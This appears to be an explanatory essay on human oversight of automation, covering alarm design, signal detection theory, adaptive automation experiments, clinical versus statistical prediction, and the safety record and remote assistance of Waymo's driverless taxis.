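Presence is the easiest of these to establish, because one can count the operators. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) gives one reason they are still there, which is that fully automating a task creates an extra monitoring task. Since people monitor poorly, an operator can spend years in the control room, doing a job that exists only because of the automation, and make no difference to how the plant runs.

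Finding out whether a system does worse without people requires comparing its results with and without them. This is hard because the operator's contribution may be very uneven. Someone who slightly slows a plant down on most days could prevent an explosion once in ten years, and a trial of a few months would probably record only the slowdown.

A hospital might require a physician to approve every dose a program recommends, even if the program makes fewer mistakes than physicians, so that patients have somebody to hold accountable. Measuring error rates would not settle whether that is a good rule. A manager or the manufacturer could be held accountable instead of the operator. An operator who is accountable but cannot realistically overrule the machine is in Woods's double bind.

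Writers often use an argument that people are vital in one of these ways to support the claim that they are vital in another. Airliners still carry pilots, for example, but regulators may require them because they improve safety, because passengers want someone to be responsible, or because nobody has yet built and certified an alternative. The presence of pilots is therefore not by itself evidence that flights would be less safe without them.

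### When more automation costs less

Whether a system does better with more human involvement depends partly on how often the machine fails and how much damage a failure does. Here are two designs for the same task, with invented figures. In option H, the highly automated design, the machine chooses and performs an action. Each use costs 1 unit if the machine works and 200 if it fails. In option M, the moderately automated design, the machine proposes an action and a person decides. Each use costs 2 units if the machine works, because the person's time costs money, but only 50 if it fails, because the person catches some mistakes and limits the damage from others.

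Let *p* be the chance that the machine fails in any one use. The expected cost of each use is:

- Option H: 1(1 − *p*) + 200*p* = 1 + 199*p*
- Option M: 2(1 − *p*) + 50*p* = 2 + 48*p*

H is the better choice only when 1 + 199*p* is less than 2 + 48*p*. That means 151*p* must be less than 1, so failures must be rarer than 1 in 151 uses. Comparing the outcomes gives the same threshold. H saves 1 unit each time the machine works and loses an extra 150 each time the machine fails, so it needs more than 150 successes for each failure to come out ahead.

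| Failure rate | Cost per use, option H | Cost per use, option M |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 4.98 | 2.96 |
| 1 in 151 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.20 | 2.05 |

If the machine keeps improving and the costs stay the same, H will eventually become the cheaper option. At 1 failure in 1,000 uses, for example, keeping the person involved costs 0.85 units more per use than it saves. An argument for human involvement that relies only on the high cost of failure will therefore stop working once the machine is reliable enough.

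But Bainbridge's argument gives reason to think that each failure will cost more as failures become rarer, because operators will have had less practice and will expect less trouble. Suppose the machine improves from 1 failure in 100 uses to 1 in 1,000, while the cost of a failure under H rises from 200 to 2,000. H still costs about 3 units per use, because the loss of human skill has cancelled out the machine's tenfold improvement, and M is still cheaper at about 2.05. If the cost of a failure levels off at 2,000, though, further improvement in the machine will again favour H once failures are rarer than 1 in 1,951 uses.

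The designer also has to know the failure rate. It takes about 450 uses in a row without a failure to rule out a rate as high as 1 in 151 with the usual 95 per cent confidence, and this assumes that the trial resembles the conditions in which the machine will be used. The consequences of a failure under M are just as uncertain, because they depend on whether the person catches mistakes. Researchers have pooled many experiments on the degree of automation to find out whether people do.

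Averages also don't show who benefits and who is harmed. The company that installs H gets the saving each time it works, while passengers or neighbours may suffer the damage when it fails. The calculation covers only performance, so it leaves out legal limits. If the law requires a named person to approve each action, H cannot be used, however low its failure rate.

### Ten minutes of manual control

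The comparison of H and M assumes that the designer must choose one level in advance. With adaptive automation, a system can run at a high level for part of a shift and a lower one for the rest. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the aim as keeping the person's workload within a proper range, since too little work can be as disastrous as too much.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) reported one of the early experiments on adaptive task allocation in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. Participants completed three 30-minute sessions in a flight simulation, where they steered by following a target and managed their fuel while an automatic system looked after the engines. They also had to notice when that system failed.

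One group took back manual control of the engine task for 10 minutes in the middle of the second session, regardless of performance. The researchers called this model-based because they based the switch on a general expectation about how people monitor. In another group, only people whose monitoring up to that point was below a set standard got the 10 minutes of manual control. The engine task stayed automated throughout for the control groups.

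During the first 40 minutes with the automation, every group was poor at detecting the automation's failures. After the manual period, both adaptive groups detected significantly more failures than before, even though the automation was running the engines again. Bainbridge had recommended regular periods of manual control mainly to preserve operators' skill, whereas the experiment showed that their monitoring improved.

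Switching people to manual control for a period helped both when everyone was switched and when the switch depended on each person's results. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a simple design. But almost nobody monitored well at first, so many people in the performance-based group probably got the manual period too, and the two methods may not have differed much in practice.

It is also unclear why the manual period helped. Participants may have learned how the engine gauges behave, realised that the automation needed watching, or benefited from a change. No group had a 10-minute break or a different extra task, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations. It also followed participants for only about 40 minutes after the manual period. An operator who gets the same 10 minutes of manual work every day for a year might stop benefiting.

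### Switches triggered by brain signals

A performance-based system has very little to measure when a person is only watching. Some researchers have therefore turned to electroencephalography (EEG), which can continuously record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, tried this with twelve student air traffic controllers in Toulouse. As a task gets harder, slow "theta" waves tend to strengthen at the front of the head, while "alpha" waves weaken further back.

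The researchers first recorded each student for three minutes in easy traffic and three minutes in hard traffic, and used the difference to build a personal index of workload. The student then worked through two 15-minute scenarios that went from easy to hard. In one scenario, extra help switched on whenever the index, averaged over 30 seconds, rose above the student's threshold. The display then hid aircraft irrelevant to the sector, showed only critical alerts, and marked the aircraft calling on the radio. The student still made the decisions, since the help only changed how information was presented.

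The help came on more often in hard traffic than in easy traffic, as intended, and the students responded faster in the scenario where it was available. Their index also rose less when the traffic got harder. In a questionnaire they rated their workload somewhat lower, but the difference was not statistically significant, though Aricò and colleagues treat it as confirmation in their discussion. A bigger problem is that the study compared help that came and went only with no help at all. If the students had had the clearer display the whole time, they might have done just as well without electrodes. The researchers worried that permanent help would leave people with too little to do, but they did not test this.

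Di Flumeri and colleagues studied the opposite problem: how to bring back someone whose attention is drifting. Fourteen professional Italian controllers supervised simulated traffic at Munich airport in two 45-minute scenarios. In one, the automation stayed at its highest level and handled nearly everything. In the other, a program used their brain signals to check their vigilance every five minutes. If their vigilance was mostly low, the level of automation dropped, and the controllers had to resolve conflicts by hand, look after a larger area and answer questions about the traffic. The level rose again when their vigilance recovered.

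Over the scenario, the vigilance score fell by 49.9 per cent with the fixed level and by 21.4 per cent with the switching. With the switching, the controllers spent about 39 per cent of the time in a state that the program classed as low vigilance, compared with 60 per cent under the fixed level. They also looked at newly arrived aircraft sooner.

The figures are promising, but the same brain score both triggered the switch and served as the main measure of success. The program had learned what low vigilance looks like from the last five minutes of a dull 15-minute session, so busier controllers might well score higher whether or not they would catch a dangerous failure. The study could not show whether they would. Di Flumeri and colleagues mention supporting performance measures in their abstract, but concede in the discussion that they had none, because they could not measure performance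 when controllers had no task to perform.

They also point out that they did not compare their system with one that switched at random moments, so the benefit might come just from having periods of manual work, as in 1996, and the brain signals might add nothing. Four of the ten authors worked for BrainSigns, a company founded by researchers in this field, so it would be good for a team without a commercial interest to run the comparison.

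### Who should decide when to switch

In 2008 Parasuraman and Wickens left open whether the operator or the system should decide when the level of automation changes. One reason to leave it to operators is that they know things no sensor picks up, such as that a storm is coming and the next hour will be busy. It also seems fair that they should control how much the machine does if they answer for the outcome. But an overloaded operator has little attention to spare for changing the settings, and one whose mind has wandered may not realise it is time to take some work back.

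An automatic trigger avoids those difficulties but creates others. *Adaptive automation* (Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter, 2018) lists the possible triggers as critical events, the operator's performance, a model's predictions, bodily signals or some mixture of these. Performance tends to reveal a problem only after it has started to do harm. Bodily signals may reveal it sooner, but a program can misread them. The Toulouse team's program correctly told easy traffic from hard about 75 per cent of the time on the recordings used for calibration. An operator may also lose track of who is doing what if the machine reassigns tasks without the operator's approval.

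Cabrall and colleagues tested how automation should respond when a driver looks away from the road. In a desktop driving simulator, 31 people had to change a CD six times on each drive. They were counted as distracted if an eye tracker showed that they had looked away from the road for 1.5 seconds. In one condition, they steered by hand and the automation took over while they were distracted. In another, the automation steered and handed control back when they became distracted. They also did one drive entirely by hand.

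Car makers were already doing something similar to handing the steering to a driver who is busy with a CD player. Cabrall and colleagues found that many 2017 models with partly automated driving returned control to a driver who stopped paying attention. The aim of this counterintuitive design is to keep drivers from relying on the automation too much.

In the simulator, drivers with automated backup stayed closer to the centre of the lane than when they drove entirely by hand, and reported the lowest workload. They preferred the backup to having control forced on them, and forced control led to larger maximum steering errors. So people accepted automation that took over without their permission, at least when it helped them and they could not have responded to a request.

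The experiment was not entirely fair to the forced handover, which is supposed to make drivers look away less often because they know they will lose the automation if they do. The researchers had told these drivers to change the CD and to look at it while they did, so they could not choose to keep their eyes on the road. The automation also steered perfectly whenever it was on, and there was no other traffic. If the automation were less reliable, letting it take over from a distracted driver could be dangerous too.

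Whether a switch gives work to the machine or to the person seems to matter more than who initiates it. A reliable machine can take work from an overloaded or distracted person without waiting for permission. Giving work back is riskier, because the person who most needs to be re-engaged is the least ready to take control. The system could propose a handover and wait for the operator to accept it, as at level 5 of the 1978 scale, or the operator's manager could schedule one for a quiet part of the shift. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy set the time for their 10 minutes of manual control in advance, so they didn't need sensors to trigger it.

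## How people respond to imperfect alarms and advice

An automated system will sometimes be wrong, whichever stage of a task it handles, so the person working with it has to decide when to believe it. Woods analysed that decision with signal detection theory, as did Parasuraman and Wickens. Engineers developed the theory for radar and communications equipment in the first half of the twentieth century, according to Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory*. Psychologists adopted it in the 1950s and 1960s to explain how people detect very faint stimuli.

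A radar operator watching a noisy screen can report an aircraft that is there (a hit), overlook one (a miss), report one that is not there (a false alarm), or stay quiet when there is none (a correct rejection). How often each happens depends partly on the operator's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell signal from noise, and partly on their criterion, which is how much evidence they need before responding. An operator who reports every blip will have more hits and more false alarms than a cautious colleague with the same sensitivity.

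Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that the same measures apply to a person, a machine or the two together, which makes the theory useful for judging joint systems.

The usual measure of sensitivity is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.05) is −1.645. One can picture the evidence from normal cases and from faults as two overlapping bell curves of the same width. The distance between their peaks is d′, and the alarm sounds when the evidence passes a point called the criterion. Moving the criterion changes both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate but not d′.

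Signal detection theory normally counts every case as either signal or noise. That works for detecting an aircraft, which is either there or not, but a pump's strainer can be a third clogged. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed a "fuzzy" version of the theory for cases that are partly signal and partly noise.

### One alarm at two thresholds

Suppose an alarm monitors 10,000 cases, of which 100 are faults. It sounds for 95 per cent of the faults and for 5 per cent of the 9,900 normal cases, so its d′ is 1.645 − (−1.645), or 3.29. It is a good detector with no bias towards sounding or staying silent, but it still produces 495 false alarms and only 95 true ones, because normal cases far outnumber faults.

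The designer now raises the threshold until the alarm detects only 80 per cent of the faults. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and d′ is still 3.29, z of the false-alarm rate must be 0.84 − 3.29, or −2.45. The false-alarm rate is therefore about 0.7 per cent.

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Faults detected | 95 | 80 |
| Faults missed | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 495 | about 71 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 16% | 53% |
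| Silences that hide a fault | 1 in 1,882 | about 1 in 492 |

The strict setting gives 424 fewer false alarms but misses 15 more faults, so it is the better choice if a miss does less than about 28 times as much harm as a false alarm. In a cockpit or a reactor, a miss could easily do more harm than that. Designers have generally preferred lenient thresholds, as Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) note in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. But the calculation assumes that operators respond to the ninety-fifth true alarm as they did to the first, however many false alarms they have heard in between.

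### What false alarms and misses do to the operator

The distinction between compliance and reliance comes from Joachim Meyer, who worked out how a rational operator would respond to an imperfect alarm. Compliance should depend only on the proportion of alarms that are true, and reliance only on how often nothing is wrong when the alarm is silent. An operator who moves from the lenient alarm to the strict one should therefore respond to alarms more readily and check the instruments more often while the alarm is silent.

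Dixon and Wickens tested the idea in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Flight Control* (2006). Pilots flew a simulated drone between waypoints while searching for targets and monitoring four gauges. A sound alerted them to system failures, and the researchers varied how often it missed failures or gave false alarms. More misses affected only reliance. More false alarms seemed to affect both reliance and compliance, but Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) explain in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* that the measurements were too coarse to show this firmly.

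Wickens and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 39 student pilots and an eye tracker. Each pilot faced ten failures. One group had no alert and another had a perfect one. A third group's alert raised three false alarms and missed one failure, and a fourth group's missed three failures and raised one false alarm. The pilots knew which kind of error to expect. When they had little else to do, every group detected every failure, and each of the three alerts made pilots faster. The results were very different when a failure occurred while they were inspecting a target.

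| | No alert | Perfect alert | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected while busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to respond while busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time before first looking at the gauges while busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Share of gaze on the gauges in quiet periods | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |

Pilots whose alert tended to miss failures checked the gauges as soon as it sounded. In quiet periods they also watched the gauges more than pilots who had no alert, so they spent less time looking for targets. Despite this extra watching, they detected fewer failures when they were busy.

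Pilots whose alert tended to raise false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after it sounded. Their full response came about 18.5 seconds later than with a perfect alert. The late first look accounts for 11.5 of those seconds, and Wickens and colleagues attribute the rest to checking whether the alarm was true. These pilots also watched the gauges in quiet periods about as much as pilots without an alert did, even though their alert missed almost nothing. They seem to have relied on the alert less, as well as complied with it less. But with about ten pilots in each group and ten failures per pilot, the percentages depend on few events.

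Dixon and colleagues therefore designed a test with many more errors. Thirty-two students used a joystick to stop a target from drifting while they monitored a gauge that the researchers had made hard to read. They had to press a button if the gauge went out of range. Each student did 80 half-minute trials, 40 of them with a failure. For one group, the alert sounded in all 40 trials with a failure and in 32 of the 40 without one. For another, it never raised a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both alerts were right in 60 per cent of trials. The remaining students had a perfect alert or none.

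The students with the miss-prone alert behaved much as Meyer's reasoning predicts. They responded to true alarms in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect alert, and caught 95 per cent of the failures their own alert missed. But their joystick control suffered, and they reported a failure in 18 per cent of the trials that had none.

False alarms hurt performance more than misses did, even though the alert that gave them never missed a failure. Students who had heard many false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, while students with no alert took 0.91 seconds in the same kind of trial. The false-alarm group also wrongly accepted about a third of the false alarms. It was the worst at detecting failures, with a d′ of 2.04, compared with 2.61 for the miss-prone group and 3.03 for the students without an alert.

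The students' joystick control was worse too, even before anything had sounded in a trial. Since this alert always sounded for a failure, they didn't need to look at the gauge until it did. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance. They suggested that false alarms make the whole device seem unreliable because people notice them immediately but may notice a miss late or never.

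The students may also have looked at the gauge early because the alert sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so they would nearly always need the information. Dixon and colleagues doubted this explanation, because such preparation should have made the students faster and they were slower. Even so, the students got much more practice at judging alarms than operators do in a plant where faults are rare, since half of all trials had a failure and the screen flashed red or green after each one to show whether the student had been right.

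Other experiments disagree about which error is worse. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that miss-prone alerts hurt performance and that a setting with four false alarms for every miss helped. In a dissertation that Wickens supervised, Colcombe found that aids with more false alarms made people worse at the tracking and memory tasks they were doing at the same time. Wickens took part in most of the experiments behind the case against false alarms, and they used similar simulations, so they do not independently confirm one another. They are still strong evidence that a false alarm affects how people respond to the next alarm, so designers cannot treat it as a brief nuisance.

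### When an aid is worse than none

In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Wickens and Dixon reviewed experiments on imperfect aids and concluded that people do better without an aid that is less than about 70 per cent reliable. Wickens and colleagues cited that figure when their own alerts, which were 60 per cent reliable, did badly.

People often rely on a poor aid, although they could in principle ignore it and lose nothing. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, they keep depending on aids that are less than about 75 per cent reliable. Busy operators have a reason to do this, because checking the instruments takes time from their other tasks. The drone experiment fits this explanation, since the same 60 per cent alerts sped up pilots who had time to spare and harmed the performance of busy ones. The 70 per cent limit is therefore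 better read as a rough average than as a standard for certifying alarms.

Reliability, measured as the percentage of correct results, can also mislead when faults are rare. In the example of 10,000 cases, the lenient alarm is right 95 per cent of the time and the strict one about 99.1 per cent. An alarm that never sounded would be right 99 per cent of the time, because 9,900 of the cases are normal. A buyer who looked only at reliability would prefer this alarm to the lenient one. The buyer needs to know the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately, as well as how common faults are.

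### A machine and a person deciding in series

The person is usually the second decision maker. An automatic monitor sounds an alarm, and then the operator examines the data, confirms or dismisses the alarm, and acts. Designers normally set the alarm's threshold to give the best balance of hits and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the alarm and the operator as one detection system and showed that this setting will not give the best performance for the two together.

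The earlier example shows why. Suppose the operator has time to investigate 200 alarms and can always recognise a fault by investigating it. The lenient threshold produces 590 alarms, with nothing to distinguish the true ones. If he picks 200 at random, he will find about 32 of the 95 faults. The strict threshold misses four times as many faults as the lenient one, but it produces only about 151 alarms, so he can investigate them all and find 80 faults.

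If he had unlimited time, the lenient threshold would be better, because he would find 95 faults instead of 80. It becomes the better choice once he can make about 497 investigations. The right threshold therefore depends on how busy the operator is, which the designer cannot learn by testing the alarm on its own. Sorkin and Woods concluded that large gains were possible if designers took the operator's workload into account. Their conclusion came from a mathematical analysis, and real operators do not pick alarms at random, but later experiments with busy pilots suggest that workload matters a great deal.

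Woods also concluded from this analysis and a related one by Robinson and Sorkin (1985) that the operator should treat the machine's output as evidence, much like a witness's testimony, and combine it with what else he knows.

In the example, the odds of a fault before the alarm sounds are 1 to 99. The lenient alarm is 19 times as likely to sound for a fault (95 per cent) as for a normal case (5 per cent), so an alarm raises the odds to 19 to 99, or a 16 per cent chance. The operator then reads a gauge, which shows a value ten times as likely with a fault as without one. This raises the odds to 190 to 99, or about a 66 per cent chance. If the alarm had stayed silent, the same reading would have left the chance of a fault at about 0.5 per cent. The alarm and the gauge are each inconclusive, but together they give the operator good reason to act.

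This multiplication works only if the alarm and the gauge go wrong independently. If both take their readings from the same faulty sensor, the gauge adds very little information. Sorkin and Woods allowed for this by assuming that the person and the machine monitor partly correlated sources.

They also found, as Woods reports, that evidence from even a sensitive detector quickly loses value if the detector is biased for or against an event. Suppose a nervous designer lowers the threshold until the alarm detects 99.9 per cent of faults. If its sensitivity is unchanged, with d′ still at 3.29, it will also sound for about 42 per cent of normal cases. Only about 1 alarm in 43 is then true, and an alarm barely changes the odds of a fault. Silence is now excellent evidence that nothing is wrong, but operators in the experiments tended not to treat it as such once they had heard many false alarms.

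Weighing evidence also requires the freedom to act on the result, which an operator caught in the responsibility–authority double bind does not have.

### Showing how confident the machine is

An ordinary alarm doesn't show the operator whether a case barely passed the threshold or far exceeded it. A likelihood alarm keeps some of that information by using more than one level, such as "possible fault" and "probable fault". These levels are a simple form of the confidence scores that many AI programs can display with their answers.

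The two thresholds in the example can serve as the two levels. About 151 cases pass the strict threshold, and 80 of them are faults. Another 439 or so pass only the lenient one, and 15 of those are faults. An operator with time for 200 investigations can check the 151 probable faults first and then 49 of the possible ones. He would find about 82 faults, compared with 32 if all the alarms sounded alike. An operator with more time could find up to 95. This requires no improvement in the detector, and the designer no longer has to guess how busy the operator will be.

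Clark, Peyton and Bustamante (2009), in *Differential Effects of Likelihood Alarm Technology and False-Alarm vs. Miss Prone Automation*, found some support for this. In a simple drone simulation, a hundred students did two flying tasks and also decided when to release a weapon, with automated help for that decision. Their decisions were most accurate with likelihood alarms.

Colcombe compared two-level and three-level alerts for aircraft conflicts and measured how well people did their other tasks at the same time. Lowering the alert threshold made people worse at those tasks, and likelihood alerts did not reduce this effect. This is compatible with Clark and colleagues' finding, because a graded alarm can improve people's decisions about the alarm and still interrupt their other work. Sound may be part of the problem, because the auditory alerts in her experiments tended to pull attention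 away from the other tasks immediately, which a silent mark on a screen might not do.

People may also use a confidence figure poorly even when they have no other task. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants judged whether a signal was present, with and without an aid that gave a yes-or-no answer and an estimate of its certainty. The researchers compared the results with mathematical models of a person combining the aid's information with their own, with efficiency ranging from perfect to very low. Participants made poor use of the aid even though they had its certainty estimate.

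In the worked example, the operator knows how often each kind of alarm is true, but a person advised by an AI program may not know how often its advice is right. The program may display 90 per cent confidence in answers that are right only 60 per cent of the time, and a person who trusts that figure will overrule the program too rarely. Woods had a similar worry about the scores that expert systems displayed. A designer can check the stated confidence against the program's record. Testing whether the display helps requires a separate experiment in which people make real decisions with and without the figure.

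## The case for taking people out

An imperfect aid can leave a busy person worse off than no aid. A designer can respond by improving the aid or, more drastically, by no longer relying on the person. Some of the evidence for the second approach is older than supervisory control.

### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of using facts about a person to make a forecast, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. In the clinical method, an expert makes the forecast by judgement. In the statistical or "mechanical" method, a formula produces it, so anyone who enters the same facts gets the same answer. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both methods, and the experts clearly beat the formula in hardly any of them.

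Later reviews agreed with him. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, drew on 136 studies and called the mechanical method "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found the mechanical method about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the 136 studies, and the experts in only 6 to 16 per cent. The rest were close to ties, which also favour the formula if it costs less than an expert's time.

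Inconsistency alone can make an expert's forecasts less accurate than a formula's. Suppose a parole officer gives each fact the right weight on average, but his judgements vary with his mood and the last case he saw. If the formula's forecasts have a correlation of 0.50 with outcomes, and this random variation has half the variance of those forecasts, his judgements will have a correlation of 0.50/√1.5, or about 0.41.

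But these studies compare ways of combining information that someone has already collected. People still have to interview the prisoner, decide which facts to record and find out what happened to earlier prisoners before a formula can make a prediction. Meehl also saw that an expert may know something the formula leaves out. A formula might predict that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg would reject that prediction.

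The broken-leg argument is a good one for letting experts overrule the formula only if they can recognise the cases it gets wrong. Suppose a formula gets 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no forecasts right, and an expert reverses 100 of them. If the formula was wrong in 60 of those cases, the total rises to 820. If it was wrong in only 40, the total falls to 780. Trials have tested how well people working with AI choose when to overrule it.

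### Removing the need for a monitor

Bainbridge argued that a person cannot effectively monitor a machine that works better than they do. One could take this as a reason to build machines that need no monitor. De Winter and Hancock (2021), in *Why human factors science is demonstrably necessary*, agree that people are poor at supervising automation, and cite an estimate that human error is the main cause of 70 per cent of aviation accidents. An inattentive supervisor may make things worse if engineers leave a fault in the machine because they expect someone to catch it.

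The 70 per cent figure counts the accidents that crews caused but not those they prevented, so it cannot show how many accidents there would be without pilots. De Winter and Hancock do not use it to argue for removing pilots. They wrote that full automation was still rare outside tightly bounded systems such as lifts and dishwashers, and they expected human supervision to remain the norm for decades.

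The case for taking people out is stronger when the machine can make itself safe after something goes wrong. A lift can stop and a car can usually pull over, but an airliner in flight cannot do either. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for plants that could stop cheaply, and removing the human monitor from such a system takes her advice one step further. Stopping can still cause trouble for other people. In *Are robotaxis finally here?*, Domonoske (2026) describes calling a driverless taxi in Los Angeles and making things difficult for construction workers who were trying to get a large truck through the intersection.

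In many cars, the automation drives while a person must watch it constantly. Researchers disagree about how dangerous this has been. De Winter and Eisma claim that Tesla ignored the research on automation's harmful effects and that there was no sign of a significant increase in fatal accidents. *Human factors and ergonomics* (2025) disputes this, citing recalls and documented deaths. Those deaths are a good reason to investigate, but settling the disagreement would require a rate of deaths per mile. Waymo offers a better test because its cars have no human driver and it publishes their mileage.

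### The crash record of driverless taxis

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of people driving in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |
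| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |

The automated cars had about 3 serious crashes, where average human drivers would have had about 58. The 95 per cent confidence interval around a count of 3 runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so luck can't plausibly explain the difference.

Waymo counts its own crashes from reports it must file with the US road safety regulator, and human drivers' crashes from police records. It leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven little, and gives more weight to the human crash rate in districts where its taxis drive most. Many minor crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo adjusts the human injury figure for an estimated 32 per cent that go unreported. It doesn't adjust the other two rows in this way, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are. All the figures include crashes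 that were the other driver's fault. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published this method in a peer-reviewed journal, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), when the total was 56.7 million miles.

In 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research group, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. Domonoske reports 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile, counting crashes of all kinds. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that IIHS studied only Waymo because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage. The IIHS study is a useful check on Waymo's own analysis, but it still relies on mileage that Waymo supplies.

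The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Many safety experts would rather compare the taxis with professional drivers, or at least with people who are driving properly. Waymo replies that nobody has figures for how far sober drivers travel. The insurer Swiss Re led a study with Waymo that used a somewhat tougher standard, insurance claims for cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Across 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than that benchmark. The comparison accounts for the better safety equipment in newer cars, but it doesn't separate careful drivers from careless ones.

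Deaths are too rare to compare separately. The United States has about 40,000 road deaths a year over 3.2 trillion miles, or about 1.25 per 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be three or four deaths over Waymo's mileage. A fleet with one death over that distance could be much safer than average or no safer at all. The national rate is only a rough guide, since it includes freeways and country roads, but Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in death rates.

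An average of past miles can also miss the risk of a new failure. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, so the record may not describe the latest one. A fault in a new version could affect thousands of cars at once, whereas human drivers seldom all start making the same mistake together. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep meeting situations they have no script for as the service spreads to more cities. These are reasons to be careful about extending the result to new places, but they don't make it likely that human drivers were safer in the existing cities.

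### The people who assist driverless cars

Waymo has taken the driver out of its cars but still uses remote staff, whose work it describes in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). When the software encounters an ambiguous situation, it can send a request to a remote assistant, who might check whether a car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software can reject the suggestion, and it usually resolves the problem before the assistant answers. A specialised team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing.

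Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any one time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drives over four million miles a week. About half are in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Covering 70 positions around the clock takes nearly 300 people working 40 hours a week. Even so, the fleet drives about 340 miles for each hour an assistant is on duty, many times what a taxi driver could cover in an hour of city traffic.

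This arrangement avoids the worst of the vigilance problem because nobody has to watch a car that is driving normally. But the software has to detect when it needs help, and a car that misreads the road with high confidence may not send a request. The assistant also has only seconds to understand a situation that someone in the driver's seat would have seen develop.

It is hard to tell how much the cars depend on this help. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The companies also said their software would ignore dangerous advice. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety engineer Philip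 Koopman disputes that such staff are merely advisers. He argues that a person pressing an accelerator pedal is still a driver, even though the pedal is also just one input to the car's computer.

The school bus incident gives both sides a little support. The assistant caused the car to break the law, which means a person is clearly still part of how it drives. But the assistant had supplied the wrong information, so an advocate of full automation could cite the incident as a reason to remove the assistant too.

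Other work has moved to the depots. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* describes sites with about 70 workers each, who park, charge and clean a fleet that has grown to over 3,800 cars. Taxi drivers used to do much of this between fares. The article does not give the number of depots, so we can't calculate the average hours of human labour per ride. The new jobs also need not go to the people who lost the old ones, since an opening in the Philippines, for example, does not help a driver in San Francisco.

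### A shrinking list of human strengths

Parasuraman and Wickens called people "still vital" in 2008. In *Are Humans Still Necessary?* (2023), Peter Hancock doubted that this would last, although he is a past president of the profession's society in the United States. Automation had already moved people from direct control to monitoring, and he expected the next step to remove them from control altogether. After that, machines might take over maintenance and perhaps even the initial design.

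Hancock's reason is mainly economic. He writes that work is "agnostic as to source, but not as to cost", so employers will use a machine once it does the job more cheaply. Automation comes first to places that engineers can make predictable, such as a lift shaft or an airport shuttle line. They can then extend it to mines and dairy farms by removing some of the uncertainty there. As machines improve and workplaces change to suit them, machines can do more of the work. Hancock suggests that engineers may eventually design workplaces that have no room for people.

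Hancock sees modern lists of human strengths as successors to the Fitts list, and expects them to fare no better. He quotes one by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman that includes drawing on deep experience, noticing what matters, working well with colleagues and accepting responsibility. Machines have already taken over some of what Fitts and his colleagues credited to people, while people hardly change. De Winter and Hancock fitted a curve to measurements of fossil skulls and estimated that the human brain has grown by less than one cubic centimetre in a thousand years. Brain size is a poor measure of what people can do, but few would expect human abilities to improve as quickly as computers have.

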